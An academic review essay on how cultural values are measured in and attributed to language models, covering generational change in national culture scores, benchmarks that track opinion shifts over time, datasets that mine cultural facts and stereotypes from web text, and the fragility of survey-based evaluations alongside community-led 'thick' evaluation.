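Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, tested this idea on dimensions modelled on Hofstede's. They sorted 495,011 people from 110 countries, surveyed between 1981 and 2014, into five generations born between 1900 and 1999. Younger generations were more individualistic and cared more about enjoying life than about duty, to the extent that their countries had developed economically. Trust showed no clear trend. Roughly half of the variation in national orientations was unique to each country, which Beugelsdijk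 and Welzel trace to differences in the countries' distant past.

A simplified version of their result is

score of country c in generation t = a(c) + b(t)

where a(c) is the country's lasting starting point and b(t) is a trend that all countries share. The gap between countries c and d is then a(c) − a(d), which stays the same however far the trend carries them both.

Hofstede wrote in 2001 that national cultures are "extremely stable over time", but his successors make a weaker claim. In *Cultures change. So what?*, his son, Gert Jan Hofstede, accepts that individualism rose substantially over the twentieth century and that power distance fell. In *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?* (2021), Van Hoorn, Maseland and Beugelsdijk summarise their 2015 study, which rebuilt Hofstede's dimensions from World Values Survey questions and compared generations.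 They call the change "absolute rather than relative", because scores changed but the differences between countries mostly stayed the same.

Both studies infer historical change from people's dates of birth, which works only if people keep most of the values they formed when young. Otherwise, an older generation may look more dutiful simply because its members are older. Constructivists have reason to doubt this assumption because they expect people to change with those they spend time with.

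### Levels, ranks and distances

Stable ranks help the national-culture account. If ranks are stable, old scores can still show which of two countries is more individualist, even if both scores are now too low. They also suggest that national averages reflect more than the particular people surveyed. If a country keeps its rank while most of its original respondents die, something must be passing the difference on, such as the schools and laws that Smith and Bond point to. Stable ranks are therefore evidence that nations matter, but they fit several accounts of why, including a constructivist one, since the categories of jock and burnout also outlasted every student in Eckert's schools.

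In 2020, Beugelsdijk, Maseland and van Hoorn were uneasy that readers cited their 2015 study as proof that cultural change can be ignored. They had found very high correlations between generations, which they thought fitted uniform modernisation best. But a high correlation cannot rule out that countries are drifting apart. If three countries score 30, 50 and 70 in one generation and 20, 50 and 80 in the next, the correlation is perfect, even though the gap between the outer two has grown from 40 points to 60.

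Other evidence suggests that some distances did grow. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared national averages on 40 questions in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries drifted apart on 27 of the questions, most of all on those about tolerance and obedience. The standard deviation of the national averages rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable. Most of the divergence came in the earlier rounds of the survey, and neighbouring countries became more alike. Two of their pairs of countries show what can happen to a ranking:

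| Question | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in a child | Australia 39%, Pakistan 32% | Australia 18%, Pakistan 49% |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada 0.49, Hong Kong 0.29 | Canada 0.74, Hong Kong 0.44 |
| Responsibility is important in a child | Canada 53%, Hong Kong 19% | Canada 47%, Hong Kong 52% |

On homosexuality, Canada and Hong Kong moved in the same direction and kept their order, but the gap grew by half. On the two questions about children, the countries switched order. Jackson and Medvedev picked these pairs as illustrations, so they do not show how often countries switch order. They also do not contradict the 2015 study. A dimension averages several questions, so it can stay stable while answers to single questions change a lot, but many benchmarks score single questions.

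A benchmark can go out of date even if the distances between countries stay the same. Suppose three countries score 30, 50 and 70, and a model's answers correspond to 52, closest to the second country. If every country then moves up by 15 points, to 45, 65 and 85, the same model is closest to the first. An audit of whose values a model matches therefore depends on the level of each country's score, and everyone agrees that these levels have moved.

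### One question at two dates

A benchmark can test whether models follow cultural change by asking about the same country at two dates. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) does this with 10,360 pairs drawn from two long-running survey series, the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. Each pair matches a country's answers to one question in an older year with its answers in a newer year, with at least 500 respondents in each survey. The pairs cover 408 questions in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. The model must estimate what percentage of people chose each answer in each year.

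One question asks Bangladeshis whether army rule is a good way to govern the country. The running totals add up the percentages from the top of the table:

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
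| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Saha and colleagues measure the change with a normalised Wasserstein distance. For a question with K evenly spaced answers, it is

W = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ |F_new(j) − F_old(j)|

where F(j) is the running total at answer j, as a proportion, and the sum covers every answer except the last. Here it comes to 0.756 / 3 ≈ 0.25. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon distance that Durmus and colleagues used, this measure takes the order of the answers into account, so a move from "very bad" to "fairly bad" counts for less than a move to "very good".

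An answer key based on the majority would not have changed for Bangladesh, since "very bad" was the most common answer both times. The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs in which opinion had shifted.

Saha and colleagues call a pair stable if the surveys are at most 0.03 apart, about the difference that chance can produce between two samples of 500 people. They call a change of at least 0.10 strong and one of at least 0.20 very strong. Nearly four-fifths of the pairs changed by less than 0.10. To avoid mistaking missing knowledge of the attitudes for a failure to follow change, they also asked each question without a year and kept the 75% of cases in which the model's answer came closest to at least one survey.

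They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey. The ranges run from the lowest model to the highest:

| Change in the surveys | Accurate for both years | Accurate for both years if the undated answer is reused | Identical answers for both years | Predicted change ÷ real change (median, identical answers excluded) |
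|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 54–80% | 64–88% | | |
| Moderate | 44–66% | 48–68% | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 |
| Strong | 23–37% | 16–25% | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 |
| Very strong | 10–20% | 0% | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 |

The models were much better at estimating the level of opinion than its change. GPT-5.4, the best of the six, was accurate for both years in 80.3% of the stable pairs but only 19.5% of the pairs with a very strong change. When opinion had shifted, a model's two estimates were usually both closer to the same survey, and each was closer to its own year's survey in only 9–15% of cases.

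The zero in the table is unavoidable, because no single answer can be within 0.10 of two surveys that are more than 0.20 apart. The comparison is more informative for the stable and moderate pairs, where reusing one undated answer worked slightly better than asking about each year.

When opinion had shifted a lot, the models usually predicted the direction of the change correctly but not its size. They also predicted a noticeable change in 30–36% of the stable pairs. For strong or very strong changes in the social survey series, models got the direction right in 94% of pairs about family but only about half of those about social inequality, possibly because attitudes to family have tended to liberalise in many countries, so a model that always predicts liberalisation can do well. Views on democracy or inequality can move in either direction after an election or a recession.

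### Forty countries on a map

Daryani and colleagues tested whether models capture more than the general trend. They placed 40 countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map of values at each of three or four surveys between about 1999 and 2023. They then asked four models to estimate the answers to the survey questions and placed those estimates on the same map.

With only the country's name, the models came fairly close to its latest position. Their average error was between 0.15 and 0.24 units, on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. Their accounts of how countries had moved were less accurate:

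| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lag behind the latest survey, no year named | 4.5 years | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 4.7 years |
| Countries for which the latest survey was the closest | 56% | 36% | 42% | 58% |
| Share of real movement predicted, ten countries with fairly straight paths | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Predicted movement of four nearly stationary countries (real: 0.097) | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.170 | 0.145 |
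| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The lag is the weakest of these findings. Daryani and colleagues found the survey closest to a model's undated answer and counted how many years old it was. No survey is newer than the latest, so random errors can only make a model look out of date. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would give an average lag of roughly eight years and pick the latest survey about 30% of the time. Gemini and Qwen clearly did better than chance, but Claude barely did. Saha and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Llama and found that its undated answers favoured the newest survey only slightly more than chance would.

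The finding that models understate cultural change is more convincing than the finding that they predict change in stable countries, at least for the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction. All four models predicted too little movement for those ten, but only Claude and GPT reliably did so across all 36 countries that moved appreciably. The finding about stable countries is based on only four (Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus), and Daryani and colleagues treat it as a description, not a tested result. It does agree with the results for the larger set of stable pairs in ChronoCulture.

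To test whether models could predict when a country changed, researchers compared each predicted change with the real change over the same years, then shuffled the predictions and compared again. Nearly every country moved towards secular and self-expression values in this period, so a model could score well by always predicting that move, but shuffling would not lower its score. Shuffling clearly lowered Gemini's score and only just lowered Claude's. It made no reliable difference to GPT's or Qwen's. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, which allow a better test, shuffling also lowered GPT's score.

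In six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, cultural change reversed direction at some point. The models' predictions also turned sharply at the right survey in seven of the 24 combinations of country and model, but only four of those seven covered at least half the real distance. Claude's predictions for Zimbabwe, for example, almost completely reversed direction at the 2012 survey but covered only 19% of the actual movement.

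### Possible explanations

The most obvious possible explanation is the age of the training text. A model trained on twenty years of articles about a country may blend old and new descriptions of it. Neither study tested this, which would require training otherwise similar models on text from different periods. A shortage of text seems less likely to explain the errors in placing countries. Four of the five worst-placed countries were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and Daryani and colleagues point out that most of these have official languages with plenty of text online.

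Both studies tested whether naming the year in the prompt helps. Daryani and colleagues found that naming the year of the latest survey changed the average error by less than 0.01 units for every model. This is a weak test, as they acknowledge, because a prompt without a year already suggests the present. Saha and colleagues also named older years. Across all the pairs, naming a year helped about as often as it hurt. After very strong changes, naming the older year reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 in all six models, while naming the newer year had almost no effect. The models therefore have a little information about the past that naming a year can bring out.

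The wording of the prompt seems to matter less. When Saha and colleagues gave Llama two other versions of the instructions for 300 pairs, individual estimates changed but the main patterns remained. Both studies asked only for figures. A model might do better if it could first write out what had happened in Bangladesh between 1996 and 2018, or look it up, but neither study tried this. Daryani and colleagues say their results show only that naming a year does not bring out the information, not that the models lack it.

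Uncertainty could also produce much of the pattern. Suppose half of all countries moved by 0.3 and the other half did not move, and a forecaster cannot tell which are which. A sensible forecast is about 0.15 for every country, which understates the change in half of them and predicts change in the rest, where there was none. Models that capture the general trend but few national histories would make both errors. Researchers could check this by comparing the models with a simple statistical forecast based on how other countries moved. Neither study included such a forecast. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the exact figures will become outdated sooner than this problem of interpretation.

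### What a date leaves unchanged

Benchmarks that record the year of every survey are a good answer to the complaint that cultural datasets cannot reflect change. With the dates, a team can at least tell whether a model's wrong answer about Canada was correct in 1999.

A dated average still treats Canada as one subject that changed its mind, although many of the people who answered in 1999 had died by 2022, and many of those who answered in 2022 had been children or lived abroad in 1999. It also doesn't show whose views changed. A rise of six points could mean that everybody shifted by six points or that a fifth of the population shifted by thirty. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their national figures can hide such differences and suggest collecting finer data, but their own rules would make that hard for small groups. A minority that makes up a tenth of a sample of 1,000 supplies only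 100 people. With so few, chance alone would typically put two surveys about 0.036 apart, which is more than the limit for a stable pair.

Dates help even less with the other meaning of "dynamic". To compare two surveys, researchers have to assume that a question meant the same thing both times. In 1996, most Bangladeshi adults could remember the military ruler Hussain Muhammad Ershad, who had resigned in 1990, but many of those who answered in 2018 could not. The shift in answers may partly reflect a new opinion of army rule and partly a change in what the words "army rule" bring to mind. Constructivists want to study how people settle such meanings with one another, and a model could predict every percentage in both years without being able to follow an argument about army rule.

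## Whether facts mined from text are culture or stereotype

A survey covers only what its designers thought to ask about. No values survey includes a question on whether Norwegian children get sweets on weekdays, but people often mention such things online, and several projects collect their remarks as cultural knowledge. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen and Varde, 2022) searched a huge collection of web pages for statements about food, clothing, rituals and similar subjects. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) extracted about 102,000 facts from academic articles.

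The results are mostly statements of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted". Zhou and colleagues argue that such statements record stereotypes, a concern raised in 14% of the papers they reviewed. Knowing how a stray remark becomes a stored fact helps in judging their argument.

### From a comment to a record

The team behind *CultureBank* started with 34,000 TikTok posts tagged #culturaldifference or #cultureshock and 720,000 English comments on them. The comments went through six steps:

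1. A classifier keeps the comments that seem to concern culture, about 400,000 of them.
2. A language model reads each comment and fills in a form: which group, in what setting, who does what to whom. Its instructions tell it to leave out practices that are common to many cultures.
3. Simple rules can turn negative statements into positive ones. "Japanese people do not tip" becomes "Japanese people tip", with a 0 for disagreement.
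4. Another program clusters similar statements about the same group and drops any cluster with fewer than five. About 13,000 remain.
5. A second language model summarises each cluster, keeping only "the dominating opinion" where comments conflict.
6. The team averages the 1s and 0s in each cluster to get an agreement level, and removes offensive material. This leaves 11,754 records about 730 groups.

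One record contains the claim that Norwegians eat sweets only on Saturdays, with an agreement level of 0.8. The custom is real, and Norwegians have a word for it, *lørdagsgodt*. But 0.8 is the share of comments that agreed, which can differ greatly from the share of Norwegians who follow the custom.

Suppose one household in ten follows some startling custom. Visitors write posts about 1 in 50 of the households where they see it, but only 1 in 5,000 of those where they don't. For every 10,000 households they visit, 20 posts would report the custom and about two would deny it. The agreement level would be about 0.9, even though nine households in ten do not follow the custom.

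*CultureBank* acknowledges this kind of bias, which arises because people often post only when something surprises or shocks them. The form also has no field for the speaker, so a Norwegian's memory of her childhood looks the same as an exchange student's account of his host family. The team recommends that future datasets record whose perspective a description reflects.

Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *No Culture Left Behind*, began with cleaner text. For their dataset, CultureAtlas, they downloaded Wikipedia pages on topics such as each country's holidays, dining etiquette and marriage customs, along with pages up to two links away. They added versions in the local language and translated them into English. This gave them 41,000 pages and 907,000 sentences.

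A filter removed sentences about particular events and kept 127,000 general statements. The team rewrote sentences so that each made sense on its own, and a language model filled in fields such as region, ethnicity, religion, age and occupation. About 21,000 sentences with these fields concerned norms that someone might break. According to one, married people in southern China give red envelopes at New Year to unmarried people, mostly children.

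A true-or-false test also needs false statements. Fung and colleagues had a language model invent them, used GPT-4 to discard the absurd ones and searched the web to check that nothing supported the rest. They label as false the statement that Indians commonly mix rice with chutney, but plenty of people in southern India do. Human judges passed 93.2% of the true statements and 92% of the false ones, but the team drew only ten examples from each stage of the process.

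Fung and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because its editors argue until they reach common ground. The resulting sentences are clean but leave out the argument, which a constructivist would consider part of the culture.

### "Pop", "soda" and whoever is talking

An American who says "pop" instead of "soda" may well come from the Midwest. The word is a first-order index because it is evidence of where she comes from, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. Once people notice the pattern and discuss it, the link between the word and the region becomes a higher-order index. An actor can then say "pop" to sound Midwestern, and a Midwesterner in New York can avoid the word so she isn't teased.

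Zhou and colleagues point out that a habit and the belief about it belong to different groups. Midwesterners call fizzy drinks "pop", but the expectation that they will is a fact about Americans. A program that mines the comment "Midwesterners say pop" stores it as a fact about Midwesterners, although the comment is direct evidence only that somebody believes it.

Zhou and colleagues take their definition of a stereotype from the sociolinguist William Labov, who used the word for linguistic forms that are the subject of metapragmatic discourse, or talk about how people speak or behave. By extension, anything a program mines from talk about a group is a stereotype, so these projects "can only learn stereotypes". Their results reflect the outlook of the people who wrote the text, in whatever situation they were writing.

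A belief can also outlast the habit behind it. Zhou and colleagues cite Barbara Johnstone's work on Pittsburgh, where people may describe "authentic" locals as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sport. The image goes back to the city's immigrant, working-class and industrial past, but many residents now work in health care or higher education. A program could find thousands of recent comments that agree about Pittsburghers and still learn mostly about an earlier population. Dating the comments would not help, because people still repeat the old image.

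The "foreign speaker" style that Elaine Chun studied shows why context matters too. Students could use it to accommodate or to mock, and when they quoted someone, a single utterance could do both, depending on how listeners took it. *CultureBank* has fields for the setting, the goal and the relation between speaker and listener, so it could in principle store the two uses separately, but its summariser might well merge them into one record saying that Asian American teenagers imitate foreign accents.

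### What survives of "only stereotypes"

In everyday English, a stereotype is a crude or unfair generalisation. Labov's definition requires only that people talk about something, so Saturday sweets are both a stereotype in his sense and an accurate description. Programs that mine descriptions of groups therefore collect only stereotypes in Labov's sense, almost by definition, but this doesn't show that the facts they store are wrong.

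A remark can be evidence of what it describes as well as of the speaker's outlook. If a Norwegian writes that her parents bought sweets only on Saturdays, the comment is evidence of what she finds worth mentioning and of what her parents did. How good the evidence about her parents is depends on what she was in a position to know.

Even members of a group seem to know surprisingly little about its typical personality. According to a review, *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, Canadians see themselves as virtually the opposite of how Americans see themselves. But when people in both countries rated a fellow citizen they knew well, the average profiles were the same. Northern Italians, southern Italians and foreigners all agree that southerners are warm and northerners are cold and organised, yet ratings of actual people show no difference.

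Whether a stereotype is accurate can depend on what it is compared with. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* found that stereotypes of Canadians and Americans match the language that people in each country use on Twitter. The stereotypes may therefore be a fair description of how people talk but a poor one of their characters. Customs are presumably easier to get right than personality, since a visitor can see what people eat, though neither paper tested this.

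Zhou and colleagues' claim about omissions is stronger, because mining discussions of culture leaves out whatever nobody remarks on. If everyone in a town pauses briefly before answering a question, nobody there is likely to post about it, and *CultureBank*'s instructions would exclude the pause anyway if it were common elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues also put their main claim more cautiously, saying that such work studies "primarily" the writers' stereotypes and only incidentally the cultures they write about. This is easier to defend than the claim that it studies only stereotypes.

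The argument does not extend to everything a language model learns, because training text also includes people ordering drinks, apologising to landlords and quarrelling about football. A food blogger in Ohio who tells readers to add a can of "pop" gives the model a first-order index of Midwestern speech, even though she is not describing Midwesterners.

It is less clear how much models learn from such text. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of 25,422 people, most of them students, in 90 societies. Respondents rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of ten situations, and the models estimated each society's average ratings. Across societies, the estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average. The models did much better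 on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour they consider vulgar. If so, models best capture the differences that people discuss, as one would expect from Zhou and colleagues' argument. But the study covered only 15 behaviours and didn't measure how often people write about each one. The models also estimated differences between societies to be less than half their measured size. This fits poorly with the idea that models mainly absorb caricatures, because caricatures usually exaggerate differences.

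A project that dispenses with source text provides another clue. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, asked GPT-4o directly for customs and had two native speakers per country judge whether the statements were specific to that country:

| Country | Specific to the country, English output | Specific to the country, local-language output |
|---|---|---|
| China | 80.8% | 59.1% |
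| Japan | 72.7% | 55.9% |
| Egypt | 56.9% | 13.4% |
| Indonesia | 40.0% | 42.1% |

Tonga and colleagues think the probable cause is a shortage of training text in the other languages. Another possibility is that English text about Egypt is often written to explain the country to outsiders, while Egyptians writing in Arabic have less need to say what is distinctive about it. Neither explanation fits Indonesia well.

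*StereoTales* (2026) found, however, that the stereotypes in models' stories changed with the language of the prompt, which suggests that models do not have a single outsider's outlook. For example, harmful associations with Christians were more common in languages whose speakers treat Christianity as the default than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

### What insiders name

One might expect people's descriptions of their own culture to avoid the outsider's bias. MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, compared such descriptions with those of language models for nine countries. Survey respondents had written, in their own words, which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. A language model sorted their answers into 11 facets, and each facet's share of the labels gave a profile of the country. These are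 some of the percentages:

| Facet | Brazil | France | India | Japan | South Korea | Average of nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 31.7 | 35.7 | 48.4 | 55.6 | 44.0 | 45.2 |
| Social practices and customs | 18.3 | 10.0 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Cuisine | 10.8 | 14.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 11.6 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
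| Communication | 3.2 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 13.7 | 6.2 |

The team then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku about each country, using 85 prompts five times each. Another model labelled the facets mentioned in each reply, and the team used the counts as a second profile. The team compared the two profiles by their correlation, by cosine similarity (which measures whether two lists have similar proportions) and by mean squared error (which gives the most weight to large gaps).

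GPT-4o matched people best in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini did in the other six countries. Claude's scores were consistently the lowest. GPT-4o and Claude matched people less well as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, but Gemini did not. With only nine countries, though, one or two could create or hide such a trend. All three models spread their attention much more evenly than people did, and their errors correlated at about 0.97. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues conclude that the models share a tourist's view of culture, picking out exotic markers and missing the deeper norms that matter to residents.

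The residents' answers do not support this contrast well. Italians named the Colosseum, Indonesians the temple of Borobudur and Germans the Berlin Wall. One French respondent listed the baguette, the beret and snails. A tour guide might have given similar answers. Some answers were less picturesque, such as a Brazilian's "family, education, financial hardship", but values and norms made up less than 7% of the labels on average. The question may have encouraged people to name monuments, since it mentioned artefacts first.

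The models' evenness may also come from the scoring, which records whether a reply mentions a facet but not how much it says about that facet. A reply with four paragraphs on temples and one sentence on sport gets the same score for both. Many prompts asked for a general description or for everything the model knew, so a long reply could touch on most facets, while a survey respondent might write two words. The team acknowledges both the yes/no scoring and the difference between the prompts and the survey questions.

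The correlation of 0.97 is partly built in too. Each model's error is its own profile minus the human profile, so the same human profile is part of every error. Let V be the variance of the human profile across facets, and N the variance of each model's departures from a perfectly even spread. If two models' departures are unrelated, their errors still have a correlation of

r = V / (V + N)

For the average human profile, V is about 145 squared percentage points. If each model typically differs from an even spread by two points, N is 4 and r is about 0.97. Models could therefore produce the paper's figure even if they had nothing in common except long, even-handed answers.

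The study shows that these models emphasise different things from residents when they describe a country. But it is weak evidence that residents offer an inside view and models an outside one, because these survey answers are also descriptions of culture. For example, a Frenchwoman may name the beret without owning one.

### Knowledge for one project, harm for another

Projects collect generalisations about groups either to teach them to models or to help models avoid them. For *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) had a language model suggest pairs of groups and attributes in 20 languages, then asked local annotators whether each pair was a stereotype. The 25,861 resulting pairs include the idea that the French love protests, which all three annotators in Thailand recognised as a stereotype. A program that mines comments about culture shock could store the same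 idea as knowledge about France.

Bhutani and colleagues use their list to test models. In one question, someone knows an "orderly" person, and the model must choose whether that person is Bahraini, Japanese, Mozambican or Somali, or answer that it is unsure. Choosing "Japanese" counts as endorsing a stereotype. Across the whole test, GPT-4 Turbo chose the stereotypical answer 43% of the time and PaLM 2 61.3%.

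A model can know a generalisation and still pass this test. Suppose that 60% of Japanese people really were orderly, compared with 50% in the other three countries. If all four nationalities are equally likely to begin with, the probability that an orderly person is Japanese is

0.6 / (0.6 + 3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

That is barely better than the 0.25 for a blind guess. "Unsure" is the sensible answer even if the generalisation is true.

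In *StereoKG*, Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) treated cultural knowledge and stereotypes as "interchangeable terms" because they found the boundary unclear. They searched Reddit and Twitter for phrases such as "Why are Germans" and gathered 4,722 statements about five nationalities and five religious groups, including atheists. They hoped the collection would make models both more culturally aware and better at recognising hate speech. Three annotators rated how far they believed a sample of the statements, and the average was only 1.36 on a scale from 0 to 4.

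Developers can't yet rely on a model to separate culture from stereotype. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and Bachmann (2026) tested stereotype detection in American, Dutch and Chinese contexts. The models found too many stereotypes and did not reliably take the cultural context into account. People's judgements also depend on where they live. Bhutani and colleagues tested 1,138 pairs in Portuguese, and at least two annotators recognised 45.4% of them as stereotypes in Portugal and 74.6% in Brazil. An earlier English version, *SeeGULL* (2023), recorded separately how many annotators inside and outside a region recognised each stereotype, which would be useful in a mined dataset too.

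The conflict is hardest to avoid when a system applies a generalisation to its user. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) gives a model cultural norms before it answers. In the paper's main example, someone asks for advice on sunscreen and the model adds recommendations about culturally appropriate clothing. Advice to cover up may help a user who dresses modestly but offend one who doesn't, and a record about a country does not show how a particular user dresses.

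## Whether a constructed account can guide building and testing

A team that accepts the case against stored generalisations still has to release a product and find out whether it works. Critics usually say that constructivists criticise country scores well but offer no system to build and no score to report. The university rector who asked Breidenbach and Nyíri what they proposed instead made the same complaint. How serious the complaint is depends on how reliable the existing scores are, since a team loses little by giving up an unreliable one.

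### How far the current scores move

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. It varied the order of the options (most to least or least to most) and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option, neither of which affects a question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a researcher who only reversed the options could report that the same model resembled a different country.

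A second test had the models rate job applicants' cover letters instead of asking them directly about values. GPT-4o had rewritten the letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Khan and colleagues varied the number of points on the rating scale, whether the model saw the letters side by side, whether it had to give reasons first, and whether it played a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, 0.77 for letters that differed in long-term orientation, but almost none (0.015) for letters that differed in power distance. Some of these changes are less trivial than reversing the options, since an applicant and a hiring manager might reasonably want different things from a letter.

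People's answers also depend on how a question is asked. Khan and colleagues compared the shifts in models' answers with differences between countries, but not with the shifts that the same changes to the questions produce in people's answers. Their results show that the scores are fragile, but not that models are less consistent than people.

Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from 15 countries would. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. The ratio was 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised on half the questions. They conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a nation than a model is.

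The second ratio is less damning than it seems, because GlobalOpinionQA records national results, which average out individual differences, while each model gave single answers, as a person would. Suppose 10% of the variance lies between countries. Two national averages then typically differ by √(2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.45, and one person typically differs from her own country's average by √0.9 ≈ 0.95. A Nigerian would therefore typically be about 2.1 times as far from the Nigerian average as two national averages are from each other. By this standard, 1.94 is ordinary, but 6.14 is far too large to explain this way.

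*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that when models answered for many countries, the results for all of them were close together near the middle of almost every scale. A country whose real score is in the middle will then look well represented, even if the model has no information about it. The paper therefore uses a measure that also takes into account how far a model's answers for a country depart from the global average.

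A test's format can produce its finding, most clearly in studies of how models value human lives. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country and people in another, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more. Khan and colleagues tested it on 11 countries using two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again ranked the countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model values lives equally when it is allowed a neutral answer. That may be too generous, since a model that states no preference can still favour one group when forced to choose, and a system that allocates scarce help would have to choose.

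None of this shows that countries are bad units. The surveys' national averages are highly repeatable, and the instability arises when researchers question a model. If they replaced "Brazil" with "Brazilian Pentecostals", reversing the order of the answer options would presumably still change the model's answers. Khan and colleagues say their work does not make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers publish their designs before running them and invite others to try to overturn the results.

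They also grouped 65 countries by one or two of Hofstede's dimensions and compared these groups with those based on all six. The groups matched at close to chance level, both in human survey data and in model responses generated for each country. A country's individualism score therefore does little to predict its other scores, and a model that matches Japan on one dimension may not match it on the others.

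### Asking the people in the picture

Thick evaluation, named after Geertz's thick description, examines what a response means in its context and to whom, not only whether it matches an answer key. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, developed it with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, using image generators. Participants wrote prompts that combined an identity with a place or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. They judged the resulting images on their own, then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately did not define a "good representation" for them.

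The participants' complaints fell into five kinds:

- incorrectness, as when the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure, had the wrong shape
- missingness, as when pictures of an island country never included a beach
- lack of specificity, as when a sari came from the wrong region
- incoherence, as when people went boating at a Sikh temple where nobody does
- connotation, as when every man in the Pakistani pictures had a beard.

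An answer key works for the first kind, because there is only one Lotus Tower. It works less well for the beards, because any one of those men could exist even though the pictures as a set repeat a foreign stereotype.

Participants also disagreed about what the pictures were for. When one Pakistani participant objected to showing "a small minority of women" in place of the wider culture, another replied that one picture in four could still show a modern woman. A third thought that ambassadors would want flattering pictures of Pakistan, while the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles. A vote on whether each picture was representative would have shown that participants disagreed, but not that they had different aims. In other cases, discussion filled a gap in knowledge. One participant described egg-breaking contests at the festival of Nauroz in Skardu, and another had never heard of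 anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi.

Qadri and colleagues recruited participants by country, but local partners decided which differences within each country mattered, and the prompts named much narrower groups than nationalities. Participants still raised nationality themselves when they asked for Sri Lanka's national bird or objected that a dress looked Arab. A constructivist can accept this, because nationality is one of the levels at which people identify themselves. The participants judged depictions of their own groups and warned that outsiders might mistake a harmful stereotype for an accurate portrait.

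The criticism that constructivists offer no score applies here. The workshops produced a list of things to look for but no ranking of image generators, and Qadri and colleagues do not claim that the list holds elsewhere. They want thick methods to complement answer keys, which they still consider suitable for landmarks and similar facts.

### Every choice in a test

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha et al., 2025) extends the argument to tests that aren't labeled cultural. It cites a finding that 28% of MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, requires culturally sensitive knowledge, and that accounting for this can change model rankings. It also gives examples from everyday tasks. A Korean email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season, which a rater using an American rubric might mark as padding. One Korean user felt a little offended when ChatGPT suddenly switched to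 informal speech, although nothing it said was false.

They divide the decisions behind a test into what to evaluate, how, and in what circumstances, and add the question of who evaluates. "How" includes the rating scale, and they cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the midpoint of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. An average of 3.5 in Osaka and 4.2 in Ohio could therefore reflect equal satisfaction. Thick evaluation has the same problem if a team wants to compare panels by turning their opinions into numbers.

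Oh and colleagues want affected communities to help set the tasks and the criteria. They warn against relying on a language model as the judge, because its cultural bias may bring the dominant perspective back into the result. Their evidence consists largely of generalisations about Koreans, Americans and East Asians, so they still use country labels, though mainly as reasons to look more closely. They describe the work as a position paper that offers no comprehensive solution or empirical test. A developer could use it as a checklist but would have to devise the test themselves.

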